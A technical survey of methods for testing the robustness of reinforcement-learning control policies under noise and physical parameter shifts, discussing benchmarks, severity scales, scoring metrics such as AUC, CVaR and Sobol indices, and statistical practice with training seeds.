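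Packer and colleagues score each episode as a success or a failure. CartPole requires the agent to balance the pole for at least 195 of 200 steps, MountainCar to reach the hilltop within 110 steps, and Acrobot to reach its target height within 80. In Pendulum, the rod must stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps. HalfCheetah and Hopper must walk 20 metres. A success rate doesn't depend on how an environment's designers shaped its reward, and it allows a fair comparison when a parameter shift alters the reward. In Roboschool, a heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and with it the reward, but not the 20-metre target. However, a success rate loses detail, since a hopper that falls after 19 metres gets the same score as one that falls at once.

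Training on each version and testing on each gives nine pairs, five of which enter the summary scores:

| | Tested on D | Tested on R | Tested on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on D | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Trained on R | not used | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Trained on E | not used | not used | not used |

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, the cube root of DR × DE × RE. The first letter of each pair gives the training version and the second gives the test version. One low success rate lowers a geometric mean sharply. For example, rates of 90, 90 and 1 per cent give a score of about 20, whereas their ordinary average is about 60. The score also combines results from policies with fixed and randomised training, so you can't tell from a low score which kind of training failed to extrapolate.

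### What the benchmark found

Packer and colleagues tested two ordinary learning algorithms, PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). A2C trains a second network to estimate returns and makes an action more likely if its return exceeds the estimate. They also combined each algorithm with two schemes meant to improve generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt runs a batch of 100 episodes in freshly drawn environments and, after an initial phase, learns only from the worst tenth. RL² gives the policy a memory of its past states, actions and rewards so that it can infer which environment it is in. The policy runs for two episodes in each environment and only the second counts, so the first serves as practice.

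Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes, or the equivalent number of two-episode trials, and then faced 1,000 test episodes. Packer and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings by success on the version used for training, so the wider test ranges played no part in the tuning. They repeated the whole search five times. The average success rates over the six environments, in per cent, were:

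| Algorithm | Network with memory | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | no | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | yes | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | no | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | yes | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt-A2C | no | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt-A2C | yes | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | no | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt-PPO | yes | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL²-A2C | yes | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
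| RL²-PPO | yes | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Without any special scheme, A2C and PPO policies trained on R did almost as well on R as policies trained on D did on D, at least when the network had no memory. Extrapolation was harder, and the size of the drop varied greatly between tasks. On CartPole, A2C without memory scored 100 per cent on default and interpolation and 93.6 on extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO scored 85.5 on default, 39.7 on interpolation and 10.4 on extrapolation.

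Packer and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the original 2018 text, they wrote that A2C and PPO generalised well and that only EPOpt combined with PPO outperformed them. In the 2019 revision, their key finding was that ordinary algorithms generalise better than the specialised schemes. The table of average results is identical in both versions, but they interpreted it differently. They first singled out the best combination, then in the revision judged the schemes across all the combinations, including the many that barely learned.

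The results for individual environments support the more cautious reading. EPOpt-PPO leads PPO by 14.6 points on interpolation, but nearly all of that lead comes from Pendulum and Hopper. On the other four tasks, the two are within five points of each other. Plain PPO had a success rate of zero on Pendulum even in the default environment, so EPOpt may have helped it learn the task rather than generalise. The Hopper gain is large, from 39.7 to 80.8 per cent, but its standard deviation across the five runs is 29 points. Plain A2C has the highest average on extrapolation.

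The oddest result came from MountainCar, where PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90.2 per cent) than on interpolation (84.1 per cent). Packer and colleagues suspected that E contained mostly easy settings. When they mapped the rewards of policies trained on D, they found higher returns in the regions belonging to E. In the largest of these regions, the push is strong and gets the car up the hill in far fewer than 110 steps.

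This is because E's push force is sampled uniformly from two intervals, 0.0001 to 0.0005 and 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as wide, so about 93 per cent of draws are strong pushes. If the logarithm of the force were sampled uniformly over the same intervals, about 70 per cent of draws would be weak pushes, and the extrapolation score would probably fall a long way.

### How researchers set severity levels

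Ranges can be chosen by trial and error. Packer and colleagues set theirs by hand so that a PPO policy trained on D would struggle at the corners of R and fail completely at the most extreme corners of E. This ensures that the benchmark isn't trivially easy, but failure at the corners is weak evidence of how a policy performs on an average draw. On MountainCar, for example, PPO's extrapolation score was 90.2, so the policy trained on D must have succeeded in at least 73 per cent of E's episodes, since the other two success rates in the score can't exceed 100 per cent. Tuning the ranges to PPO's failures can also put PPO at a disadvantage when it is one of the algorithms being compared.

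Dulac-Arnold and colleagues publish four fixed difficulty steps for each of their robots. They redraw the parameter while the agent trains, but a tester could apply the same ranges to a frozen policy. For the cart-pole, whose pole has a default length of 1.0, the steps are:

| Step | Pole length | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 3.0 | 1.65 |

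Each step widens the range of pole lengths, but under uniform sampling it also raises the average length. For the four-legged robot, the steps only lengthen the shins, from the default of 0.25 up to 2.0, eight times the default.

The humanoid's steps are more misleading for anyone testing a frozen policy. Its default joint damping, or resistance to joint movement, is 0.1. The "easiest" step draws damping from 0.6 to 0.8, the next from 0.5 to 0.9 and the third from 0.4 to 1.0. Only the fourth, 0.1 to 1.2, includes the default. A narrow range is plausibly easier for an agent that learns within it, because the conditions vary less. But a policy trained at 0.1 would face damping at least six times the default on the easiest step.

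Chen and colleagues step outwards from nominal in equal amounts. For gravity, morphology and motor strength in the three MuJoCo tasks, their levels are:

| Level | Multipliers | The lower one as a division |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | ÷ 1.11 |
| Q2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | ÷ 1.25 |
| Q3 | 0.7 and 1.3 | ÷ 1.43 |
| Q4 | 0.6 and 1.4 | ÷ 1.67 |

Raising and lowering a parameter by equal amounts does not change it by equal ratios. At Q4, the upper setting multiplies gravity by 1.4, while the lower one divides it by 1.67. The mismatch is minor near the nominal value but grows with distance from it. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the motor-strength levels are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2. Doubling the strength (Q4) counts as the most severe shift because 2 is further from 1 than 0.1 is, although 0.1 leaves the arm with a tenth of its strength. By ratio, Q4 would be the mildest level.

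The labels also mean different things for different parameters. In a lunar-landing task, Q4 includes a wind force of 30 newtons. In one of the maze tasks, it is an adversarial change to the agent's actions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge has no numerical distance from nominal. Readers can therefore use Q4 results to compare two policies under the same conditions, but not to tell whether one kind of perturbation is more harmful than another.

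Another option is to borrow ranges from robotics projects. Chen and colleagues base a compound shift for Hopper on a humanoid project called OmniH2O, with masses from 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal. For an arm that pushes an object, they follow an earlier study of transfer from simulation to real robots and use a range of 0.03 to 32 times nominal. The heaviest arm in one test has about a thousand times the mass of the lightest, compared with 1.4 times for Hopper. Both ranges have a published precedent, so precedent alone isn't enough to decide how far to shift.

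Measurements from real hardware give a firmer starting point. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues used hardware logs to find a delay of 83 milliseconds and an error of 0.020 radians in the executed commands. Both values correspond to Q2, the second of four levels of increasing severity. Basing the levels on measurements does not by itself show that simulated scores predict real performance.

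### Why equal numbers are not equal shifts

Suppose a tester runs Hopper with σ = 0.2 on the sensors, then with σ = 0.2 on the motors, and then with 20 per cent more mass, and finds that the sensor noise reduces performance the most. These perturbations are not equivalent, even though the numbers match. On the tilt sensor, a typical error is as large as the maximum lean Hopper is allowed. On a motor, σ = 0.2 is a fifth of the maximum torque. Much of the motor noise also cancels out from step to step, whereas the extra mass stays constant.

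The ranking of the three depends on the sizes the tester happened to choose, as does any ranking of which perturbations hurt most. Published scales make this easy to overlook. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, for instance, use the same standard deviations for observation noise and action noise: 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 at their easy, medium and hard levels.

Relative sensor noise, scaled to each reading's usual spread, removes the mismatch between units, but it works less well when the policy controls a quantity so tightly that its reading has little spread. If a good policy keeps the torso almost upright, the tilt reading hardly varies and receives very little noise, even though balance may depend on it most. The method also doesn't help with mass or gravity, which stay constant within an episode.

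Expressing shifts in physical parameters as ratios to their nominal values removes the units. The choice between sampling these ratios uniformly and log-uniformly matters most for wide ranges. With mass multipliers from 0.03 to 32, as in the pushing task, uniform sampling would make the arm lighter than nominal in only 3 per cent of episodes, while log-uniform sampling does so in about half. Shifts of the same ratio can still differ in difficulty. Halving a motor's strength may leave a robot unable to stand, while doubling it may do little harm, and halving or doubling friction may have quite different effects.

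Physical tolerances let a tester compare perturbations across categories by expressing each one as a multiple of the error an engineer would expect. Suppose a robot's mass is known to within 5 per cent and its tilt sensor has a typical error of 0.01 radians. A 20 per cent mass shift is then four times the expected error, and noise of σ = 0.2 on the tilt is 20 times. The tester could compare both at four times the expected error by reducing the tilt noise to σ = 0.04. This is the most useful of the three remedies for deciding what to fix on a particular machine. It isn't available for Hopper, which has no physical counterpart with a data sheet, and the answer for one robot may not hold for another with better sensors.

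A tester could also match perturbations by their effect, for example by finding the size at which each one halves a baseline policy's return. These sizes are useful for comparing other policies with the baseline, but not for ranking the perturbations themselves, because they were chosen to reduce the baseline's return equally.

### One parameter at a time, or several together

The number of parameters decides how thoroughly a tester can search. Take four parameters with five values each, 20 episodes per setting and Hopper's limit of 1,000 steps per episode:

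| Design | Settings | Episodes per policy | Steps at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 4 × 5 = 20 | 400 | 0.4 million |
| Every pair of parameters | 6 × 25 = 150 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Full grid | 5⁴ = 625 | 12,500 | 12.5 million |
| Random joint draws | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |

If the nominal value is one of the five, some settings repeat, leaving 17 distinct settings in the one-at-a-time design and 113 in the pairwise design. A fifth parameter would add five settings to the one-at-a-time design but multiply the full grid by five, to 3,125. Chen and colleagues train SAC for one million steps, so testing on the four-parameter grid would take over 12 times as many steps as training, though each test step takes less computation because the agent is not learning.

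Chen and colleagues vary one parameter at a time in their main grid. On Hopper they test three parameters at eight shifted values each, for a total of 24 settings. Running 20 episodes per setting for each of five training seeds takes 2,400 episodes per algorithm. A full grid combining the same values and the nominal value of each parameter would have 729 settings and need 72,900 episodes per algorithm.

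Sweeps that shift one parameter at a time are easy to interpret, because only one thing has changed when the score drops, but they miss interactions between parameters. Cutting a hopper's motors to 80 per cent strength or making its body 20 per cent heavier leaves it with roughly four fifths of its usual torque relative to its weight. Doing both leaves it with two thirds, which neither sweep covers. If the body is 20 per cent heavier and the motors are 20 per cent stronger, the ratio is unchanged and the task may be barely harder than the original.

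The results of a sweep also depend on how the other parameters are set. On Hopper, they stay at their nominal values. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, Chen and colleagues move one parameter beyond its training range and let the rest vary as they did in training. The average score then reflects some interactions between parameters, but a low score can't be attributed to the shifted parameter alone.

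A two-parameter grid shows directly how the parameters interact. Packer and colleagues' map of MountainCar rewards, with push force on one axis and the car's mass on the other, showed an interaction that was not visible in the interpolation and extrapolation scores. Covering every pair of four parameters takes six maps, but a tester who knows some of the physics can usually pick the one or two pairs most likely to interact, such as mass and motor strength.

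Random joint sampling changes every parameter in every episode, and the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 1,000 episodes, as in Packer and colleagues' tests, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, but this applies only to the average over the chosen distribution. If each of the four parameters is divided into five equal bands, there are 625 combinations with an average of 1.6 episodes each, which is too few to find a small region where the policy always falls.

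The designs work well in sequence. A tester can sweep each parameter alone to find where the score starts to fall, map the two pairs that look most problematic around those values, and then draw all the parameters jointly from their full ranges to check for unexpected results. With 20 episodes per setting and 1,000 joint draws at the end, the four-parameter case takes 2,400 episodes, about a fifth of the number needed for the full grid.

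## Turning test returns into robustness scores

Whether the tester sweeps one parameter, maps a pair or draws them all at random, the outcome is a long list of returns. To compare policies or perturbations, the tester has to reduce the list to a few numbers, and that choice can change which policy looks robust. Seven scores recur in this literature:

| Score | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
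| Mean test return | average return in one setting, or over a distribution of settings | How much reward does the policy collect? |
| Retention | return under the perturbation ÷ nominal return | What share of its own nominal return does it keep? |
| AUC | sum of returns over severity levels × step between levels | How much return does it collect across the whole range? |
| Reference-normalised score | 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) | Where does its return R lie between two fixed reference returns? |
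| Success rate | share of episodes that meet a criterion | How often does it do the task? |
| Worst case | lowest mean return among the settings | How bad is the worst setting? |
| Mean of the worst fraction | average of, say, the lowest 10 per cent of returns | How bad are the bad cases on average? |

### Retention and AUC on one agent

Zhao and colleagues trained PPO on Walker2d without noise and tested it at several severities. For noise, severity is the scale σ. For parameter shift, it is the spread of the distribution that supplies each episode's physics. Their average returns give these scores:

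| Perturbation | Return at 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.4 | Retention at 0.2 | Retention at 0.4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,723.9 | 2,522.2 | 937.8 | 68% | 25% | 1,437 |
| Action noise | 3,678.8 | 2,096.3 | 919.7 | 57% | 25% | 1,339 |
| Transition noise | 3,756.3 | 3,133.5 | 2,528.6 | 83% | 67% | 1,884 |
| Parameter shift | 3,725.1 | 3,228.7 | 2,462.3 | 87% | 66% | 1,883 |

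For observation noise, retention at 0.2 is 2,522.2 / 3,723.9, or 68 per cent, and the AUC is 0.2 × (3,723.9 + 2,522.2 + 937.8) = 1,437. The four returns at severity 0 all come from the same nominal condition, so their spread, from 3,679 to 3,756, is most likely sampling error. Dividing by their pooled average of 3,721 would be slightly fairer, but would change each retention figure by at most about one percentage point.

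Transition noise and parameter shift have almost the same AUC, even though their curves cross. Parameter shift does less harm than transition noise at 0.2 and more at 0.4, and these differences nearly cancel in the sum.

AUC also mixes a policy's nominal skill with its rate of decline. The nominal return alone makes up 52 per cent of the AUC for observation noise. Two invented policies show what can follow:

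| Policy | Return at 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.4 | AUC | Retention at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,300 | 12.5% |
| B | 2,200 | 2,150 | 2,100 | 1,290 | 95% |

Policy A scores best on AUC because its nominal return is so high, although its return has nearly collapsed at the highest severity. Dividing each AUC by the value it would have if the return never fell from its nominal level removes this advantage, but the score then ignores how high the returns are, so a policy that collects 300 at every severity would get a perfect score.

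AUCs are comparable only if they come from the same severity levels. Zhao and colleagues published AUCs of 966, 846, 2,141 and 2,114 for this agent, in the order of the table, so they must have used other levels, which the paper doesn't list. Their AUC for transition noise is 2.2 times their AUC for observation noise, but with the three levels above, the ratio is only 1.3.

Retention is meaningless when returns are negative. The Thrower policy trained on 100 seeds fell from −49.8 to −93.7 under sensor noise, a retention of 188 per cent. Rewards for staying upright also keep retention above zero when an agent fails at its task. A hopper with a nominal return of 3,234 that stands still for eight seconds under heavy noise keeps 31 per cent of its return without hopping.

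### Putting tasks on a common scale

Returns on different tasks have different units, so Chen and colleagues convert them to a reference-normalised score before averaging. For Walker2d they set R_min to 1.63, the return of a policy that acts at random, and R_max to 4,592.3, the return of an expert policy. On this scale Zhao and colleagues' agent scores about 81 in the nominal environment and 20 under the strongest observation noise. Chen and colleagues don't clip the result, so a policy can score below 0 or above 100.

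The scores depend heavily on the two reference returns. In the lunar-landing task these are −213.9 and 136.9, so a return of zero earns 61 points. The upper reference is an expert's return on some tasks, a "solved" threshold on another, and one learning algorithm's return on two more. A stronger reference algorithm would have lowered every score on those two tasks.

A different reference could also have changed the ranking. Suppose algorithm X scores 80 and 40 on two tasks and algorithm Y scores 50 and 65, so X leads by 60 to 57.5 on average. If a weaker reference raises every score on the second task by half, Y leads by 73.75 to 70. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, that the choice of baseline can favour one algorithm in this way. They examine a remedy that sets the weights on tasks and baselines by solving a two-player game, which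 prevents any algorithm from coming first through the weighting alone but increases statistical uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues use the same two references for every perturbation of a task, so a low score can mean either a weak policy or a hard setting. Telling which requires a reference policy trained on the perturbed environment.

Dividing by episode length is a riskier kind of normalisation. Glossop and colleagues give the cart-pole between 0 and 1 point per step, then divide the total by the number of steps the episode lasted. An episode that averages 0.8 but fails at step 50 therefore scores higher than one that averages 0.7 for all 250 steps, although their totals are 40 and 175.

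Success rates avoid most of these problems but depend on the threshold. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) presents a training method that widens the range of simulated physics as long as the policy succeeds often enough, and reports that the method let returns fall as far below the optimum as the success threshold allowed. A single success criterion can also miss safety violations. In Chen and colleagues' drawer task, the robot arm succeeds if it opens the drawer by more than 0.30 metres. Two algorithms had success rates of 99.6 per cent, but one kept its joints within their safety budget in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none.

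### The worst case and the worst fraction

The goal in robust reinforcement learning is often to maximise return under the least favourable transition function in some set. A tester can approximate this worst-case return with the lowest mean return among the tested settings. Adding settings can lower this score but never raise it, and a single setting in which no policy can succeed gives every policy the same low score.

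The minimum is also biased downward, because the lowest estimate may partly reflect bad luck in the test episodes. Suppose a policy has the same true return in all 24 of Hopper's shifted settings. The lowest of the 24 estimates will still fall about 1.9 standard errors below that return on average. The tester can remove this bias by using one batch of episodes to find the worst setting and a fresh batch to measure the return there.

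The mean of the worst fraction is less sensitive to one extreme value. Its technical name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting it for safety-critical tasks and defines it for losses, where high values are bad. For returns the inequality turns round:

CVaR_α(R) = E[ R | R ≤ q_α ],

where q_α is the return that a share α of cases fall at or below. If a policy gets 3,000 in 18 episodes and 500 in two, its mean is 2,750 and its worst tenth averages 500. A policy that gets 2,700 every time has a slightly lower mean and a far better worst tenth.

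The tester also has to say whether the fraction is taken over episodes, settings or training runs. The worst tenth of episodes in one setting reflects bad starting states and unlucky noise, while the worst tenth of settings reflects the physics that the policy can't handle. The worst tenth of training runs shows how badly training with the algorithm can go. A tenth of 20 episodes is only two, so the estimate will be rough.

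### Ranking perturbations by slope and half-return point

The simplest way to rank perturbations is by the return lost per unit of severity. A related measure is the severity at which the return falls to half its nominal value, found here by drawing straight lines between the tested levels. For the Walker2d agent:

| Perturbation | Loss per 0.1, from 0 to 0.2 | Loss per 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.4 | Return halves at |
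|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 601 | 792 | 0.28 |
| Action noise | 791 | 588 | 0.24 |
| Transition noise | 311 | 302 | above 0.4 |
| Parameter shift | 248 | 383 | above 0.4 |

Action noise reduces the agent's return the most at first, but beyond σ = 0.2 each further step of observation noise reduces it more than the same step of action noise. By σ = 0.4, the agent retains a quarter of its return under either. A slope is therefore informative only when reported with the interval it covers. Slopes for the two types of noise also aren't directly comparable, because σ = 0.2 on a sensor is not the same disturbance as σ = 0.2 on a motor.

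Half-return points are easier to read, but drawing straight lines between test levels can misplace them. Glossop and colleagues' PPO agent kept an almost ideal score as the constant force added to its actions rose to 5 newtons, then failed abruptly beyond that. If they had tested only at 0 and 10 newtons, a straight line would have suggested a steady decline. Testing more levels around the drop solves this problem.

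### Variance-based sensitivity indices

Slopes describe one perturbation at a time. If several environment parameters vary together, the tester can instead calculate how much of the variation in return each one accounts for. With Y as the mean return in a setting and Xᵢ as one parameter, the first-order Sobol index is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y).

To get the numerator, fix Xᵢ at a value, average the return over all the other parameters, repeat for the other values of Xᵢ, and take the variance of these averages. The denominator is the variance of the return over all settings. Suppose a hopper's body is normal or heavy and its motors are normal or weak, with all four combinations equally likely:

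| | Normal motors | Weak motors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal body | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Heavy body | 2,800 | 600 |

The returns have an overall mean of 2,300 and a variance of 970,000. The average return is 2,900 with a normal body and 1,700 with a heavy one. Each average is 600 from the overall mean, so the variance of the averages is 600² = 360,000 and the index for mass is 360,000 / 970,000 = 0.37. The table is symmetrical, so the motors also have an index of 0.37.

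The indices of all the parameters and their combinations add up to 1, and the remaining 0.26 is the interaction between mass and motor strength. Adding it to each parameter's own index gives that parameter's total index, which is 0.63 for both. Varying one parameter at a time would have shown a loss of only 200, about 7 per cent, for either the heavy body or the weak motors, and missed the collapse when they coincide. First-order indices can miss interactions too. If the return were 3,000 whenever motor strength suited the body's mass and 1,000 whenever it didn't, both first-order indices would be zero.

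The indices also depend on how often each parameter value occurs. If only one hopper in ten has a heavy body, the index for mass rises to 0.50 and the index for the motors falls to 0.15, even though the returns are unchanged. The resulting ranking of parameters therefore applies to one assumed distribution, and is justified only if the tester has a good reason for assuming it. A full grid like the 625-setting one described earlier already contains the averages needed to calculate the indices. The tester should use mean returns per setting, since random variation between episodes would inflate the denominator.

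Several studies have come close to this use. *Stochastic Approach for Modeling a Soft Robotic Finger with Creep Behavior* (2023) applied Sobol indices to the parameters of a finger model, without reinforcement learning. It found that the first-order indices summed to 1, so interactions between parameters contributed nothing to the variance in the model's output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a Sobol analysis on game-playing agents, but varied two settings of its attention measure rather than the game's parameters.

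Two studies of a real cart-pole instead used derivatives, which measure how strongly the motion responds to small changes in each parameter. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed the system with trained controllers in the loop and noted that derivative-based measures can bound Sobol indices under certain conditions. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used a sensitivity analysis to choose which parameters to randomise in training. They analysed the cart-pole without a controller, so their indices don't measure a policy's robustness. None of these four studies calculates Sobol indices for a frozen policy's return with respect to environment parameters.

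### Training seeds and test episodes

Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds produces two different policies, and one may be much more robust than the other. For a claim about an algorithm, the unit of replication is therefore the training run, and extra episodes with the same policy can't replace additional runs. Episode returns are first averaged within each training seed, and the mean and its uncertainty are then calculated from the seed averages.

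With S training seeds and E episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( σ_seed² / S + σ_episode² / (S × E) ),

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean returns and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Taking 500 and 800 as plausible values:

| Seeds × episodes | Total episodes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
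| 12 × 20 | 240 | 153 | ± 337 |
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 177 | ± 391 |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 237 | ± 659 |
| 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 224 | ± 622 |
| 3 × 128 | 384 | 292 | ± 1,254 |

Zhao and colleagues' 12 × 20 design gives an interval about half as wide as the 5 × 20 design of RobustRLlib's main grid. Even 5,000 episodes don't make up for having too few seeds. The last row is the design that Chen and colleagues use for the G1 humanoid and the drawer. The intervals use Student's t-distribution, whose multiplier is larger with fewer seeds: 2.20 for 12 seeds, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. Treating Zhao and colleagues' 240 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 61, too small by a factor of 2.5.

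Episodes are the right unit when the claim is about one finished policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies fixed policies for a simulated car, with a maximum failure rate of 5 per cent, and runs 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and randomised physics. Twenty episodes would be too few for such a certificate, because a policy with no failures in 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

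### How many seeds are enough

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) bases the number of seeds on statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group in a comparison needs roughly 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the true difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, gives an example with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per group, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

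The formula casts doubt on one result from the Walker2d table. At severity 0.2, the agent loses 426 more points under action noise than under observation noise. Zhao and colleagues print spreads of ±570 and ±593 but don't say what "±" means. If these are standard deviations across the 12 seeds, Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, gives t = 1.79, below the roughly 2.07 needed for significance. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 30 seeds per condition. Under the same assumption, the gap between observation noise and transition noise at this severity is significant, with t = 2.81.

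Published advice on small samples conflicts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends bootstrap intervals by default. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed seed averages with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and uses the spread of the resulting means to set the interval. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 seeds and favours Welch's test with a significance threshold below 0.05.

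Jordan and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. The intervals became reliable only at 10 to 100 seeds, depending on how the team weighted the scores, and the team advises using at least 100. With five or 12 seeds, a t-interval alongside a plot of every seed's score is safer than a bootstrap interval.

An interval cannot account for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. Patterson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that fails badly in about 5 per cent of training runs on one task. Ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure, in which case the interval is too high and too narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds and found the same problem. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first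 runs happened to agree.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposed the interquartile mean for studies with few runs. It drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This suits an average over many tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible. In a robustness test, though, it can discard the failures the tester is looking for, and Patterson and colleagues object to it on similar grounds. They suggest tolerance intervals for judging how a newly trained policy might perform. Such an interval estimates the range of scores that contains, say, 90 per cent of all policies the algorithm would produce, and it doesn't shrink to zero width as more seeds are added.

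Success rates across seeds need a confidence interval designed for proportions. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals and reports 92.9 to 100 per cent when all 50 training seeds succeed. The same formula gives a lower limit of 76 per cent when all of 12 seeds succeed, and 57 per cent when all of five do.

### Paired tests and many comparisons

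Pairing episodes makes better use of the available seeds. The tester can subtract one policy's return from another's in each episode pair, average the differences within each training seed, and test whether the seed averages differ from zero.

The same applies to two perturbations of the same policies. Each of the 12 Walker2d policies has one return under action noise and another under observation noise, and a policy that does well under one probably does well under the other. If the correlation between the two returns were 0.5, a paired test of the 426-point difference would give t = 2.53, which is significant. The correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, so benchmarks should release the return of every training seed in every setting.

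Large grids can also produce false positives. Zhao and colleagues compare three algorithms on five tasks with four kinds of perturbation, which makes 60 pairwise tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about three would be significant even if all the algorithms were equally robust. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0008 here. Holm's correction applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/59 to the next and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences.

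*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the procedure to compare a new method with three sets of baselines on ten tasks. It applies Welch's test to ten runs per method, with a separate Holm correction for each set of baselines. After correction, 28 of the 30 differences remained significant.

RobustRLlib's main grid has 220 perturbations, half for algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment and half for algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. Each of the 20 algorithms is therefore tested on 110 perturbations, which gives 2,200 average returns. Five seeds are too few to support a separate claim about each one. Chen and colleagues average over the settings within each kind of shift, then over the kinds within each task, and then over the tasks. This gives one score per algorithm and stops a parameter with many tested values from dominating it. A tester who wants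 to make claims about particular perturbations should choose a few comparisons before looking at the results.

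## Which perturbations hurt most in simulated balancing and walking

Published rankings of perturbations conflict. Zhao and colleagues concluded from five simulated tasks that policies are most sensitive to sensor noise. Glossop and colleagues found that cart-pole policies cope well with disturbances to their actions but less well with false readings or forces on the pole. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed the bodies of four simulated robots and saw many trained policies fail completely. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team changed, by how much and for how long.

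### Noise and parameter shifts on five tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO and DDPG for four million steps in each of five nominal MuJoCo environments. Two are balancing tasks, Inverted Pendulum and Inverted Double Pendulum. In the second, the cart carries two poles, one hinged on top of the other. The other three are Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The researchers then tested each trained policy under observation noise, action noise, transition noise (physical parameters redrawn at every step) and parameter shift (the same parameters redrawn once per episode).

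Zhao and colleagues vary different physical parameters depending on the task. In Inverted Pendulum they vary the masses of the cart and pole, and in Inverted Double Pendulum the masses of the cart and both poles. In Hopper and Walker2d they vary body mass, friction, gravity and a constant horizontal wind. In HalfCheetah they vary the same parameters except wind.

The table gives the AUC for every combination, averaged over 12 training seeds. A lower score means more damage, and bold type marks the lowest score in each row.

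| Task | Algorithm | Observation noise | Action noise | Transition noise | Parameter shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | PPO | **130** | 363 | 995 | 942 |
| | TRPO | **183** | 201 | 679 | 676 |
| | DDPG | **95** | 245 | 607 | 609 |
| Double Pendulum | PPO | **923** | 2,111 | 7,495 | 7,014 |
| | TRPO | **715** | 1,281 | 3,024 | 6,104 |
| | DDPG | **525** | 962 | 2,377 | 2,216 |
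| Hopper | PPO | **593** | 609 | 1,242 | 1,640 |
| | TRPO | **644** | 683 | 1,639 | 1,623 |
| | DDPG | **353** | 582 | 1,042 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 966 | **846** | 2,141 | 2,114 |
| | TRPO | **895** | 1,296 | 2,654 | 2,648 |
| | DDPG | **544** | 1,115 | 1,551 | 1,929 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,030 | **773** | 1,989 | 1,871 |
| | TRPO | 1,046 | **906** | 2,322 | 2,265 |
| | DDPG | 1,153 | **944** | 1,856 | 1,964 |

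The AUC scores are easiest to interpret on Inverted Pendulum, where an episode earns at most 1,000 points. One PPO variant in the same paper scores 999.9 there under parameter shift, so the steps between severity levels must add up to about 1, and each AUC is roughly the average return over the levels. On that reading, plain PPO earned about 94 per cent of the maximum under parameter shift, 36 per cent under action noise and 13 per cent under observation noise.

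If the same levels apply to Walker2d, they must extend well beyond 0.4, because PPO's returns under observation noise at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 average 2,395 but its AUC is only 966. The AUC ranking therefore gives a lot of weight to very strong noise.

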